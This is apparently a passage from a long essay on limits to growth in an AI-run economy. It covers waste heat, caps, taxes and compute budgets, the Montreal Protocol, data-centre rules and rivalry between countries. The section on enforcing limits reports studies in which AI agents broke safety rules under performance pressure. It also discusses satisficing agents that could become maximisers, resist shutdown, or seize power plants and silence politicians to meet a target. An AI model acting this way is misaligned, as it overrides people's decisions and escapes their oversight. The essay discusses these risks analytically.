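Six doublings of energy use would bring the added heat to 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.4 watts per square metre. This would affect the heat balance about as much as all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air, which Earth System Science Data puts at 2.37 watts per square metre, though the two effects would not last equally long. After just under thirteen doublings, people would be adding as much heat as Earth absorbs from the Sun.

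| Added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Energy use (TW) | Eventual warming | Years at 1% growth | Years at 2.3% growth | Years if energy use doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 | 0.7°C | 410 | 180 | 6 |
| 9% | 10,500 | 6°C | 630 | 280 | 9 |
| 72% | 88,000 | 42°C | 840 | 370 | 12 |
| 100% | 122,000 | 54°C | 880 | 380 | 13 |

The warming figures are too low because the formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas. With feedbacks, 2.4 watts per square metre would eventually warm the planet by nearly 2°C rather than 0.7°C.

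The middle two rows come from *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), which estimates how long a civilisation could keep increasing its energy use before making its planet uninhabitable. Balbi and Lingam took 6°C as the point where rapid warming might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide, and 42°C as roughly the point where the planet could begin losing its water to space. They found that at 1% growth, a civilisation would lose habitable conditions within about 1,000 years. They counted from 1800, when people used about a thirtieth of today's energy, so the table, which counts from now, gives shorter times.

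Exponential growth makes these dates hard to postpone. Cutting the heat from each unit of energy to a tenth would delay them by 230 years at 1% annual growth in energy use and by 100 years at 2.3%. If energy use doubled every year, the delay would be a little over three years.

### Whether energy use keeps up with output

Those dates apply to economic growth only if energy use grows as fast as output, and it has grown more slowly in the past. Rice University reports that world energy use rose sixfold over the 75 years covered by a standard energy review, while the economy grew fourteenfold. Energy use doubled about twice for every three doublings of output. The Energy Institute's *Global electrification reaches tipping point as energy demand hits record highs* (2026) puts growth in energy supply at 1.7% in 2025. At that rate, added heat would take about 240 years to reach 1% of sunlight.

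If the historical ratio held, an economy that doubled every year would reach the 1% mark in about nine years instead of six, and match the Sun in about nineteen instead of thirteen. The ratio might not hold in an industrial explosion, because robots building mines and factories would need more energy than the service-led growth that the IEA expects from AI. But a clean automated economy would probably double closer to every three years than every year, and would then take about eighteen years to reach the 1% mark even if energy use kept pace with output.

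### Growth on a fixed supply of energy

Energy use on Earth must level off at some point, but it is less clear that economic output must. Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), argues that output would stop growing soon after energy use does. Efficiency gains would help for a while, but electric motors have little room to improve, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical best. Once those gains ran out, all growth would have to come from things that need hardly any extra energy, such as counselling or trading in art.

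Suppose these activities make up half the economy when energy use levels off, and output keeps growing by 2.3% a year. The share of physical goods would fall to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, fuel and materials would cost almost nothing compared with people's incomes. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because one person could afford to buy the entire supply and raise the price. If physical goods could never fall below a quarter of the economy, output could double only once, over about thirty years, before growth stopped.

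Economists usually reply that economic value can grow without using more energy. GDP measures what people pay for, and they will pay more for a better medicine even if it takes no more energy to make. An essential good can also become a tiny part of the economy without anyone buying up the whole supply, as food has in America, where farming is less than 1% of GDP. But farming's share fell partly because farmers grew more food, while Murphy is describing a fixed supply of physical goods.

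With a fixed supply, the outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, as it did for capital and nature. If people readily accept more music or medical advice in place of more physical goods, the elasticity is above 1 and output can keep growing. If it is below 1, people spend a growing share of their income on the scarce physical goods, and growth stalls. Murphy gives good reasons to expect slower growth when energy use is fixed, but does not show that growth must stop.

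Curtis and Lugauer added waste heat to a standard growth model and found that, in the long run, output can grow only as fast as heat per unit of output falls. If heat per unit falls by 0.4% a year, growth settles at 0.4%, and if it doesn't fall, the economy stagnates. This result is more useful than the model's dates, which are far too early. In its simulations, waste heat warms the planet by 1 to 2°C by 2100, whereas the heat balance gives less than 0.1°C for the same growth in energy use. The model also assumes that people would not respond by investing more in reducing heat per unit of output.

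Energy efficiency can improve much more in computing than in motors or lamps. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, estimate that chips could eventually do about three million times as many calculations per joule as they do now. The amount of computing could then double 21 times on a fixed supply of energy. That could support a great deal of growth in science, software and entertainment, but it would do little to provide physical goods such as bigger houses.

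### Solar panels, sunshades and space

Fossil and nuclear fuels add heat by releasing energy that would otherwise have stayed stored in them. Wind turbines and dams add almost none, since they use energy that would have become heat anyway. Solar panels add some heat if they are darker than the surface they cover, because they absorb light that the surface would have reflected. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) treats solar power as being as safe as wind and hydropower, which is nearly right.

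Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black and perfectly efficient solar panels would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of energy they produce. Real panels can add more. Desert sand might reflect 35 of every 100 units of sunlight that reach it. A panel that reflects only 10 would absorb 25 more units than the sand. If the panel is 20% efficient, it would produce 20 units of electricity, adding 1.25 units of heat per unit of electricity, compared with three for a coal or nuclear plant. Over dark forest or sea, the same panel might add almost no heat.

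Solar power on Earth also has a limit. According to Do the Math, covering all the land with 20% efficient panels would supply about 7,000 TW, or 350 times today's energy use. Davidson and colleagues estimate the potential at about 3,000 times today's use, which would require much more efficient panels that also cover large parts of the sea. The maximum is the 174,000 TW of sunlight that reaches the planet. Capturing all of it would warm the surface by about 27°C even without feedbacks, because the Earth would no longer reflect any light.

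A society could offset its waste heat by reflecting sunlight with particles in the upper atmosphere or shades in space. To cancel waste heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs, it would have to block about 1% of the light. If waste heat grew to equal the absorbed sunlight, it would have to block all of the light. Shading would also leave less light for crops and solar panels.

Moving production into space avoids heating Earth, as long as the energy is used there too. A solar station that beams power down still heats the planet when people use that power. A data centre in orbit could send down only its results, but it would need large radiators, because in space it can lose heat only by radiation. At 60°C, a gigawatt data centre would need a panel of nearly a square kilometre, radiating from both sides.

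Zhu and Zhu point out that launching the equipment also releases heat on Earth. If a rocket burned 1,000 tonnes of methane to lift 100 tonnes of equipment, and each kilogram of equipment used 100 watts in orbit, the equipment would have to run for about two months to offset the heat from the launch. SpaceX has already applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres.

The Sun gives off about three billion times as much energy as the Earth absorbs, but expanding into space to use it would postpone the limit by only about 31 doublings. At 2.3% growth a year, energy use would match the Sun's output in about 1,350 years. If energy use doubled every year, it would take 44 years. Murphy estimates that another 1,100 years of 2.3% growth would bring energy use up to the output of the whole galaxy, which light takes about 100,000 years to cross.

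### A tenth planetary boundary for AI?

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose making AI's heat a tenth planetary boundary. They would measure the waste heat AI adds, minus the heat and greenhouse warming it helps prevent. They also warn that the world will warm by 1.5°C within 6.5 years, a threshold they associate with irreversible ecological collapse.

AI's waste heat has almost no effect on the countdown to 1.5°C. Zhu and Zhu estimate that the climate system can take up another 1.42 × 10²³ joules before it crosses that threshold, and divide this by the 2.19 × 10²² joules it now gains each year to get the time remaining. Nearly all of that gain comes from greenhouse gases. Averaged over Earth's surface, the electricity that data centres used in 2025 comes to about 0.0001 watts per square metre. The planet's energy imbalance is 1.36 watts per square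 metre, more than 12,000 times as large.

Zhu and Zhu also suggest that unchecked AI could shorten the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat alone to shorten it to five years, AI would have to give off an average of about 200 TW over that time, ten times the power people now use for everything. A month later, Zhu and Zhu (2026) undercut the proposal in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, where they calculate that all direct human heat comes to only 1/36 of the imbalance and conclude that eliminating it would not delay the breach.

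Earth System Science Data puts human-caused warming at 1.37°C in 2025 and rising by 0.27°C a decade, so the world will probably pass 1.5°C around 2030. Greenhouse gases would be the cause, and 1.5°C is a political target rather than a known point of collapse. For now, the carbon dioxide from a data centre's power supply warms the planet far more than the heat from its chips.

Waste heat from AI could matter later. If data centres' energy use kept growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, their heat alone would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in about 64 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* estimates that 15% annual growth would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years, but it applies the growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use. If the calculation started from data centres' energy use alone, the result would be about 100 years.

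Even then, a separate boundary for AI would make little sense, because a watt from a data centre warms the planet as much as a watt from a steelworks. It would be simpler to count all waste heat towards the existing climate boundary of 1 watt per square metre. Waste heat alone would exceed that boundary after fewer than five more doublings of energy use, even if people removed all greenhouse warming.

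Waste heat is easier to reverse than carbon dioxide, since people stop adding it as soon as they switch the machines off. But the oceans warm slowly, so if energy use grew very fast, the warming would become noticeable late. With the heat capacity that Zhu and Zhu use, doubling energy use every year would warm the surface by only about 0.1°C after six years, but by 1°C after nine years and about 12°C by the time people were adding as much heat as the Sun does. To prevent this, a government would have to limit energy use several doublings before anyone could feel the warming.

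## How limits could be enforced on an AI economy

A government could enforce environmental limits on an AI-run economy by giving the AI systems the goal of staying within them. It could also restrict what anyone, human or machine, may take from nature, whatever the systems' goals are. O'Neill and colleagues, who make the fullest case for putting AI under such limits, want to do both.

### The economic alignment problem

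The "alignment problem" in AI research is the difficulty of making AI systems behave as people intend. O'Neill and colleagues argue that the problem is also economic, because companies that compete for profit and growth will build AI that serves profit and growth. They also write that if developers create AGI in an economy whose goal is endless growth, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal", and that a superintelligent system might then treat people as resources for its own expansion.

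The claim about companies is well supported, since companies already sell AI for drilling and advertising. O'Neill and colleagues argue for the claim about AGI's own goals but don't demonstrate it. Developers train language models to predict text, then reward them for completing tasks and for giving answers that people or automated graders approve. GDP is not part of this training. A system might pick up a harmful goal from it, but a publicly owned laboratory in an economy without growth would run the same risk if it used the same methods.

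Experiments show that AI agents under pressure to perform sometimes break safety rules. In *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026), Ling, Han and Wang tested eight models on 828 cases set in simulated economies. The pressure came from a user's request, from others in the simulation, or from the agent's own performance target. The models broke safety rules in 8.5 to 40.6% of cases. *ManagerBench* (2025) found that models rated the harmfulness of options much as people did, but many still chose the harmful one to meet an operational goal. A target for planting trees could have the same effect as a target for profit, so these results are a better argument for restricting what agents may do than for changing the economic system.

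The argument is more convincing about haste. Companies racing each other have reason to skimp on safety tests and to run data centres on whatever power they can get soonest, and a society that cared less about growth could wait. O'Neill and colleagues would therefore turn the leading AI laboratories into not-for-profit bodies, or replace them with an international one like CERN, the European physics laboratory. But public ownership is not enough to protect nature. Soviet planners dried up most of the Aral Sea by diverting two rivers to grow cotton, although no private company was making a profit. The planners had production targets, so the example fits the complaint about growth better than the complaint about profit.

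The rest of the policy list deals mostly with livelihoods and power. It includes a job guarantee, shorter working hours, progressive taxes, maximum incomes, citizens' assemblies and a preference for AI tools over agents that act on their own. Only resource caps and environmental taxes limit throughput directly. Shorter hours would also reduce it today, because people who work less produce less, but they would have almost no effect on output once machines did the work. The more production is automated, the more a post-growth economy would have to rely on caps and taxes.

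### Aiming for enough

O'Neill and colleagues also want AI to "satisfice", which means meeting several thresholds instead of maximising one quantity. Exceeding one threshold doesn't make up for missing another. Suppose a country wants an income of at least 100 and at least 75% of its forest left. One plan gives an income of 140 and leaves 60% of the forest, and another gives 115 and leaves 80%. An AI that maximises income picks the first plan, while one that satisfices picks the second. O'Neill and colleagues would take the thresholds from the Doughnut, and they find it harder to imagine a disaster if AI is tasked with "getting us into the Doughnut" than with maximising GDP.

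Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) worked out how a simple agent could do this in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*. They give the agent a range of acceptable results instead of a score. For example, it might have to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most €10. If it has bought four for €3, it must buy six more for at most €7. At each step the algorithm chooses among actions that keep the task achievable. There are usually several, so it can prefer cautious ones.

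However, the guarantee covers only the average result. An agent could keep average carbon dioxide below the high-risk line of 450 ppm by accepting an even chance of ending at 350 or 500 ppm. The average would be 425 ppm, but half the time the world would end up at 500 ppm. Dima and colleagues discuss extra safety criteria that could steer an agent away from such gambles. Their method also needs a complete model of the agent's surroundings, which nobody has for the Earth.

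Asking for certainty instead of an average creates a different danger. If an operator tells an AI to make it as certain as possible that carbon dioxide stays below 450 ppm, the AI is still maximising, but now the quantity is a probability. Even at 99%, it could raise that probability slightly by seizing the remaining coal plants or silencing politicians who might reopen them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this point about an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips, which might keep using up resources to recheck its count. Setting a required level of confidence, such as 95%, and a deadline would reduce the danger.

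A limited target would not be enough to restrain an AI that could alter itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* describes an agent whose target is an expected nine paperclips, which it meets once it is 90% sure of having built ten. It could also meet the target by turning itself into a maximiser, and nothing in the target counts against doing so. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves more generally that under many decision rules, including satisficing, most possible goals favour actions that keep more outcomes open. In the game Pac-Man, for instance, most goals are easier to reach if the player stays alive. By the same logic, an AI might resist being switched off. But "most possible goals" is a mathematical category, and the proof does not show how likely developers are to train a goal of that kind.

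The best defence of satisficing is that many thresholds together rule out many extreme plans. The Doughnut's social minimums include political voice, so an AI that seized the power grid to protect the climate would fail another part of its task. But the thresholds protect only what people have thought to list and measure. Limits that hold whatever the AI's goals are would be safer, and they would have to be enforced from outside the AI.

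### The Earth alignment principle

Gaffney, Carrero-Martinez and colleagues (2025), in *The Earth alignment principle for artificial intelligence*, propose a standard for judging AI from outside. They want AI's development and use to promote the stability of the planet, and they set three criteria:

1. AI should speed up the shift to production and consumption within planetary boundaries, or at least not obstruct it.
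2. People everywhere should have fair access to AI tools for sustainability, and power should not become concentrated.
3. AI should support trust, social cohesion and reliable information.

The third criterion is included in an environmental standard because societies with more trust are thought to find it easier to agree on protecting what they share. A system counts as strongly aligned only if it meets all three criteria, from its development to its use. The Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Aligning AI development with planetary and societal sustainability* recommends that governments label AI systems that clearly threaten the Earth's stability as "high" or "unacceptable" risk. Companies would have to report their AI's effects on society as well as on the environment.

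Those labels would be hard to apply because the same model can forecast wind for a power grid and look for oil. Regulators would have to judge uses instead of models. But the threat to the planet comes from millions of uses added together. Hardly any of them is a threat alone, so each could pass the test.

The Exponential Roadmap Initiative's follow-up, *New White Paper Calls on AI Hyperscalers to Align with Planetary Limits* (2026), is easier to check. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, are expected to help clean energy grow faster than AI's demand for power, and to reduce their emissions and resource use in absolute terms after a temporary rise. These expectations are voluntary, though, and include no shared ceiling for the companies.

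### Caps, taxes and compute budgets

A resource cap sets a legal limit on total resource use. The government issues permits that add up to the limit, and companies need one for every tonne or kilowatt-hour they use. A Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, charges companies for each unit of damage and lets them decide how much damage to do. A compute budget limits the number of calculations that a person or organisation may run. Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) discuss all three for AI in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI*. They expect that models which reason at length will always be able to use more computing, and that developers will therefore use any efficiency gain to run more calculations.

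To see how a cap and a tax differ, suppose a region's factories emit 120 − p million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year when each tonne costs them p dollars. A tax of $40 a tonne brings emissions down to 80 million tonnes. A cap of 80 million tonnes does the same, and permits then trade at $40. Now suppose AI lets the region double its output three times, and each doubling also doubles the amount factories want to emit at any given price.

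| Size of the region's industry | Emissions with a $40 tax (million tonnes) | Emissions with the cap (million tonnes) | Permit price under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 80 | 80 | $40 |
| 2 times | 160 | 80 | $80 |
| 4 times | 320 | 80 | $100 |
| 8 times | 640 | 80 | $110 |

The permit price never passes $120, because at that price the factories can eliminate their last tonne of emissions by switching to a clean substitute. Without one, the price would keep rising until the cap stopped the growth.

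A cap also limits electricity use when chips become more efficient. If new chips did twice as much work per kilowatt-hour, and demand responded as strongly as recent figures for AI suggest, electricity use would rise by 15% under a fixed tax. Under a cap it would stay level, and any extra computing would come only from the chips' greater efficiency.

A fixed cap is expensive if officials set it at the wrong level. Suppose each tonne in the example really does $60 of harm, however many are emitted. Once industry has doubled, the best level of emissions is 120 million tonnes. The $40 tax allows 40 million tonnes too many and the cap allows 40 million too few, and each mistake costs $400 million a year. Once industry has quadrupled, the tax's error costs $800 million a year and the cap's costs $3.2 billion. The cap does better than the tax if harm rises steeply beyond 80 million tonnes, as it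 might near a tipping point.

Existing caps on pollution have proved both too loose and too tight. The European Union's carbon market issued too many permits, and after the 2008 recession their price fell from nearly €30 to below €5, which gave companies little reason to cut emissions. In southern California's market for nitrogen oxides, permit prices rose more than tenfold in 2000 when an electricity shortage forced old power stations to run at full capacity, and regulators had to take the power stations out of the market. California's carbon market now has a price ceiling, at which the state sells extra permits. That prevents such a spike, but in an AI-driven industrial explosion companies would keep buying extra permits, and the cap would become a tax with no fixed limit on emissions.

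A government could also keep raising a tax as output grew, but legislatures are slow to do so. The US federal tax on petrol has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has more than halved its value.

A tax on data centres would have to be very high to restrain them. The economists Shafik Hebous and Nate Vernon-Lin proposed 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the average American grid, this equals about $140 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which is high by present standards. But electricity is such a small part of the cost of AI that the tax would make an AI data centre only about 5% more expensive over five years. Assuming the same response to prices as before, demand would fall by a little over 5% and, at the present growth rate of 17% a year, recover in about four months. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) add in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that such a tax would penalise data centres that run on clean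 power and encourage companies to move abroad.

One proposal is a trading system for AI, modelled on carbon markets. Whether it would limit total computing depends on its design. Many carbon markets give companies free permits in proportion to their output, using a benchmark for efficient production. If a regulator allowed each AI company 90% of the industry's average computing per answer, a company that gave three times as many answers would get three times as many permits. This rewards efficiency and gives companies less reason to relocate, but it caps total computing only if the regulator also scales all the permits down to a fixed total.

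The effect of a limit also depends on whether it applies to energy or to calculations. By O'Neill and colleagues' figures, the energy efficiency of leading AI chips has doubled about every 23 months. If that continued, data centres held to today's electricity use could do almost forty times as much computing in ten years, so an energy cap would do little to stop AI's growth. A cap on calculations would stop that growth, and better chips would then cut electricity use every year. Christoph (2026), in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes tradable computing permits weighted by risk. These are meant to make AI safer and might not reduce electricity use, because less risky computing can use just as much power.

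Wiesner and colleagues would go further and reserve the most intensive AI for uses that clearly benefit people or the planet, such as cancer research, rather than holiday planning or advertising. Somebody would then have to judge millions of uses. A cap avoids this by leaving the choice to whoever will buy the permits, but an advertising company can often outbid a hospital for them.

These limits on computing would do little about mines and factories. In Binder's calculations, chips and robots are a small part of a fully automated economy, and most of its throughput comes from machinery, construction and energy. But a compute budget tight enough to prevent full automation would also keep throughput down. Once the robots exist, the caps have to apply directly to carbon dioxide, land and water.

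### How the Montreal Protocol worked

The most successful global cap so far is the Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. It covered five CFCs and three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. For the CFCs, rich countries had to freeze production and consumption at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. The treaty counted consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country could not meet its target by closing a factory and importing the same chemicals. It also weighted each chemical by the damage it does to ozone, which let countries start with the chemicals that were cheapest to cut.

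The Montreal Protocol's trade rules discouraged countries from staying out. Members could not buy CFCs from non-members. Later, they also could not sell CFCs to non-members or buy refrigerators and air conditioners containing CFCs from them. A country outside the treaty therefore lost customers each time another country joined. The treaty took effect only after countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so the early members did not have to act alone. Poor countries had ten extra years to comply, and from 1990 a fund paid their costs of switching. China and India joined only after the rich countries had agreed to set up that fund.

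Governments tightened the cap as the science and the substitutes improved. By 1992 they had agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 1996, and poor countries ended theirs by 2010. The United States combined tradable permits with a tax, partly to stop permit holders from keeping all the gains from higher CFC prices. Every country in the United Nations has joined the treaty, and use of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99%. The ozone layer is within its planetary boundary, and a UN scientific assessment in 2022 projected that it would return to its 1980 thickness by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. Recovery is slow because some CFCs stay in the air for a century.

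Cheap substitutes made this much easier. Electronics companies had used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and many found that water worked as well or that they could skip the cleaning. Chemical companies developed other refrigerants and could profit from selling them. But not all the substitutes were ready in 1987. Companies had largely dropped their research in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it when a limit looked likely again. So the cap helped create the substitutes that made it affordable. Some of the substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and governments had to agree in 2016 to phase those down too.

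The treaty has also survived cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and researchers used air samples to trace much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and emissions fell sharply within about a year. Other countries can detect CFC emissions by sampling the air, but they can't detect a calculation in a data centre that way.

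Carbon dioxide is harder to limit than CFCs were, because CFCs came from a small industry with a few dozen producers, while fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy. Solar power and batteries have made the task easier because they can replace some fossil fuels. Nobody can sell a substitute for a cleared forest or an extinct species, so nobody has a commercial reason to welcome limits on those losses.

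### Rules for data centres

Existing rules for data centres mostly require companies to report their energy use, run their sites efficiently or wait for a grid connection. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026) maps the law in eleven jurisdictions and finds that it usually applies to buildings rather than AI models. Where the rules cover models, they concentrate on training and neglect everyday use. It recommends that companies publish the energy each model uses and that people have a right to turn off AI features they don't need.

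The European Union has gone furthest in requiring reporting. Since 2024, data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment have had to report their annual energy use, water use, waste heat and share of renewable power. Many operators missed the first round, and the European Commission publishes only totals, so outsiders can't compare sites. A separate EU law requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document their energy use, but they give the figures only to regulators. Reporting doesn't directly reduce energy use, but governments would need it to enforce a cap or a tax.

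Germany's 2023 energy efficiency law sets standards for data centres. Those that open from July 2026 may use at most 20% more electricity than their computers need, and must pass on some of their waste heat, for example to heat homes. These rules cut waste but don't limit how many data centres companies build.

The EU's carbon market also limits data centres indirectly, by capping emissions from the power stations that supply them. When a data centre draws more power from the grid, the price of permits tends to rise and other emitters have to emit less. Emissions from the power stations and factories in the market were about half their 2005 level by 2024, although subsidies for renewable power account for part of that fall. The carbon market is the closest existing model for limiting an AI economy, because it works the same way whether a person, a chatbot or a robot uses the electricity.

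Ireland has imposed a more local limit by restricting data centres' connections to its electricity grid. Data centres used 5% of the country's metered electricity in 2015 and 14% in 2021, when the energy regulator tightened the conditions for new connections and the grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. Their share still rose to 22% by 2024, because companies kept filling sites that already had contracts. Some developers asked to connect to the gas network instead and generate their own power. Under a policy the regulator adopted in December 2025, a new data centre must provide generation or storage to match its demand, and must eventually cover 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power. It is too early to see the policy's results, but the Dublin restrictions show that a limit on new connections takes years to slow total use.

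Over a hundred organisations want governments to go further. In the Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, they call for moratoria or caps on data centres' energy demand, with priority for homes, schools and hospitals when power is short. They also want technology companies to end contracts that help the oil and gas industry find and extract more fuel.

Local moratoria have a mixed record. Amsterdam stopped approving new data centres for about a year from 2019, then limited where companies could build them and how much power the centres could use. St. Charles, a city in Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium in 2025 after residents objected to a proposed site near the city's wells. Such a pause can protect an aquifer or allow time to add grid capacity. It does less for the climate if the company builds somewhere else. When Singapore held back new data centres from 2019 to 2022, developers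 built across the border in Johor, Malaysia, which within a few years had one of the fastest-growing clusters in Asia. Singapore generates nearly all its electricity from gas, whereas Malaysia burns a lot of coal, so the move probably raised emissions.

### Restraint among rivals

Countries that limit growth could lose industrial and military power as well as data centres. Binder argues that if one American state bans robots, the factories will move next door, and if the United States gives them up while China does not, China will soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much, including weapons. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to prevent every other country from starting, and Binder expects that "someone would say yes."

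If a country held its output constant while a rival of the same size doubled its output every year, the rival would be 16 times as large after four years. A small country could be a threat too. If a country with 1% of the world's output doubled its output every year, it would match today's world output in less than seven years, provided it could get the materials.

A country that limits damage rather than output would lose much less. If it gave up fossil fuels and doubled roughly every two years, it would be four times its original size after four years, while its rival would be 16 times its original size. That gap is still dangerous. Binder expects that coal and natural gas could power growth long after cheap oil ran out, so the gap could keep widening. Other protections, such as filters and water treatment, might slow growth only slightly. Competition is therefore an objection to a strict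 cap on carbon dioxide too, but a much stronger one to the post-growth position.

Treaties have sometimes limited even military competition. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, though dozens could build them. But a country can give up nuclear weapons and still become rich, whereas giving up automated production would mean giving up enormous wealth. Treaties on economic activity have done worse when the penalty for breaking them was small. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions but had no trade penalties. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was about to miss its target.

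Trade measures could supply the missing penalty, as they did for CFCs. Since January 2026 the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports of steel, cement, aluminium, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity, so that foreign producers gain less by polluting. The charge doesn't apply to computing, so a company can serve European customers from a coal-powered data centre abroad without paying it. More fundamentally, trade penalties work only on countries that need to trade. Binder expects a fully automated industrial sector to need nothing from the rest of the economy. A large country with its own ore, energy and chip factories could then ignore a boycott.

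Controlling chips might work for longer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, produce nearly all of them. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Bornstein and Bedi think this pushed Chinese developers such as DeepSeek to find more efficient methods, which brought them close to the leading models at a fraction of the cost. So the controls limited hardware much more than capability. They might still slow a build-up of robots, which would need very many chips.

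The countries that control the supply of chips have so far used it for security and commercial advantage. If the United States denied chips to others while its own industry doubled every year, that would protect American power but do nothing for the climate. To enforce an environmental limit, the controlling countries would have to accept the same limit themselves and let others check their compliance. This would be easier than inspecting what an AI was computing, because monitors could count large data centres and power stations from satellites and measure carbon dioxide and cleared land.

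A coalition would also have to form early. If countries with 80% of the world's output held their output level while the others doubled theirs every year, the others would catch up in two years, and the coalition's markets would steadily matter less to them. By comparison, countries took thirteen years to sign the Montreal Protocol after the first warning that CFCs could destroy ozone.

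## The case for growth and abundance

Countries that held back their output would lose industrial and military power, as well as medicines, homes and leisure that a larger economy could have provided. Poor countries would lose the most. Some defenders of growth therefore reject the idea of living within fixed limits. Others accept that nature has limits but think that technology, or better laws, can keep a much richer world within them.

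### Problems that nobody foresees

The physicist David Deutsch argues against sustainability as a goal in "Unsustainable", a chapter of his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He points out that sustaining people means giving them what they need, while sustaining a way of life means stopping it from changing, and that these aims often conflict. A society that carves a statue in each generation can carry on as before, but one that cures a childhood disease needs new farming methods to feed the additional children who survive, and those methods bring new problems. In this sense all progress is unsustainable, and people survive only by solving each problem as it comes. Kagach's *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook* quotes the main passages.

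Deutsch adds that no plan for managing resources can prevent a disaster whose cause is still unknown. He imagines carbon dioxide causing catastrophic warming in 1902, when the world had no computers, hardly any atmospheric physicists, and few countries rich enough to build sea walls. Nobody could have prevented the disaster, because nobody would have foreseen it. More wealth and more physicists would have helped, although people at the time might have considered both luxuries. Deutsch accepts that prevention is useful, but only as a small part of a strategy that depends mainly on the ability to recover from mistakes.

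In *Climate Change and the Joys of Punishment*, Lea-Henry (2019) applies this argument to climate policy. He thinks governments concentrate on cutting emissions when they should be looking for cures, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air or cooling the planet artificially. He says catastrophe would follow even if emissions stopped tomorrow, but climate scientists now expect warming to roughly level off once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero. The cures are also far from ready. In 2023, methods other than planting trees and managing land removed about 1.3 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, roughly what the world emits from fossil fuels in eighteen minutes.

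The history of the ozone layer shows the danger of relying on solutions that come later. The chemist Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on ozone, pointed out that industry could have developed compounds based on bromine, which destroys ozone far more effectively than the chlorine in CFCs. An ozone hole might then have covered the whole world by the 1970s, before chemists knew enough to explain it. Deutsch could fairly say that this is a reason to have more chemists, but it is also a reason to test a new chemical before releasing millions of tonnes of it.

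Deutsch's principles support some firm limits. *Book Review*, a reader's summary of *The Beginning of Infinity*, quotes his moral rule "Thou shalt not close off the paths for error-correction." Wiping out a species is an error nobody can correct. Another reader objects there that Deutsch's argument would hold even if half the world died, as long as the survivors could keep making progress. A third replies that Deutsch believes in individual rights and would never accept such a loss. If so, he needs a criterion besides the growth of knowledge for deciding which risks are acceptable.

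Knowledge can also keep growing under a limit on throughput. The world spends about 2% of its output on research, while Israel spends about 6%. If every country matched Israel, world research spending would triple without any growth in output. Some research, such as training large AI models, needs a lot of energy, so a very tight cap could slow it. But most of an economy's energy and materials go into buildings, transport, food and goods.

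### How far away the limits are

Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute, calls sustainability "a disastrous concept" because a way of producing something only has to last until people invent a better one. Oil replaced coal in many uses while coal was still plentiful. He would call a resource sustainable only while its supply can grow along with the economy. Whale oil and guano fail this test even though whales and seabirds reproduce.

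This is a sensible test for fuels and materials, but the atmosphere also fails it, because its capacity to take up carbon dioxide safely does not grow with the economy. Burning fossil fuels is therefore unsustainable by Crawford's own definition, however much coal is left.

Crawford grants that infinite growth on a finite planet is impossible, but he thinks the limits are too distant to affect any decision today. The Earth receives almost ten thousand times as much energy from the Sun as people use. As the waste heat figures showed, energy use would reach a limit of that size in about four centuries if it grew by 2.3% a year, but in thirteen years if it doubled every year. Crawford also estimates that deposits of several important metals are at least about 100 times annual use. Without recycling or new discoveries, a stock of exactly 100 times annual use would last 47 years if use grew by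 3% a year and 17 years if it grew by 20%.

Readers of Crawford's newsletter, The Roots of Progress, raised a similar objection. Crawford told one of them that the limits are so far away they are "practically infinite". The reader answered that digital workers and self-copying machines could bring the limits much closer, and that it might be too late to agree on restrictions once people had settled distant parts of the solar system. Crawford's confidence is reasonable at the growth rates of the past two centuries, but much less so in an industrial explosion.

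### Easter Island

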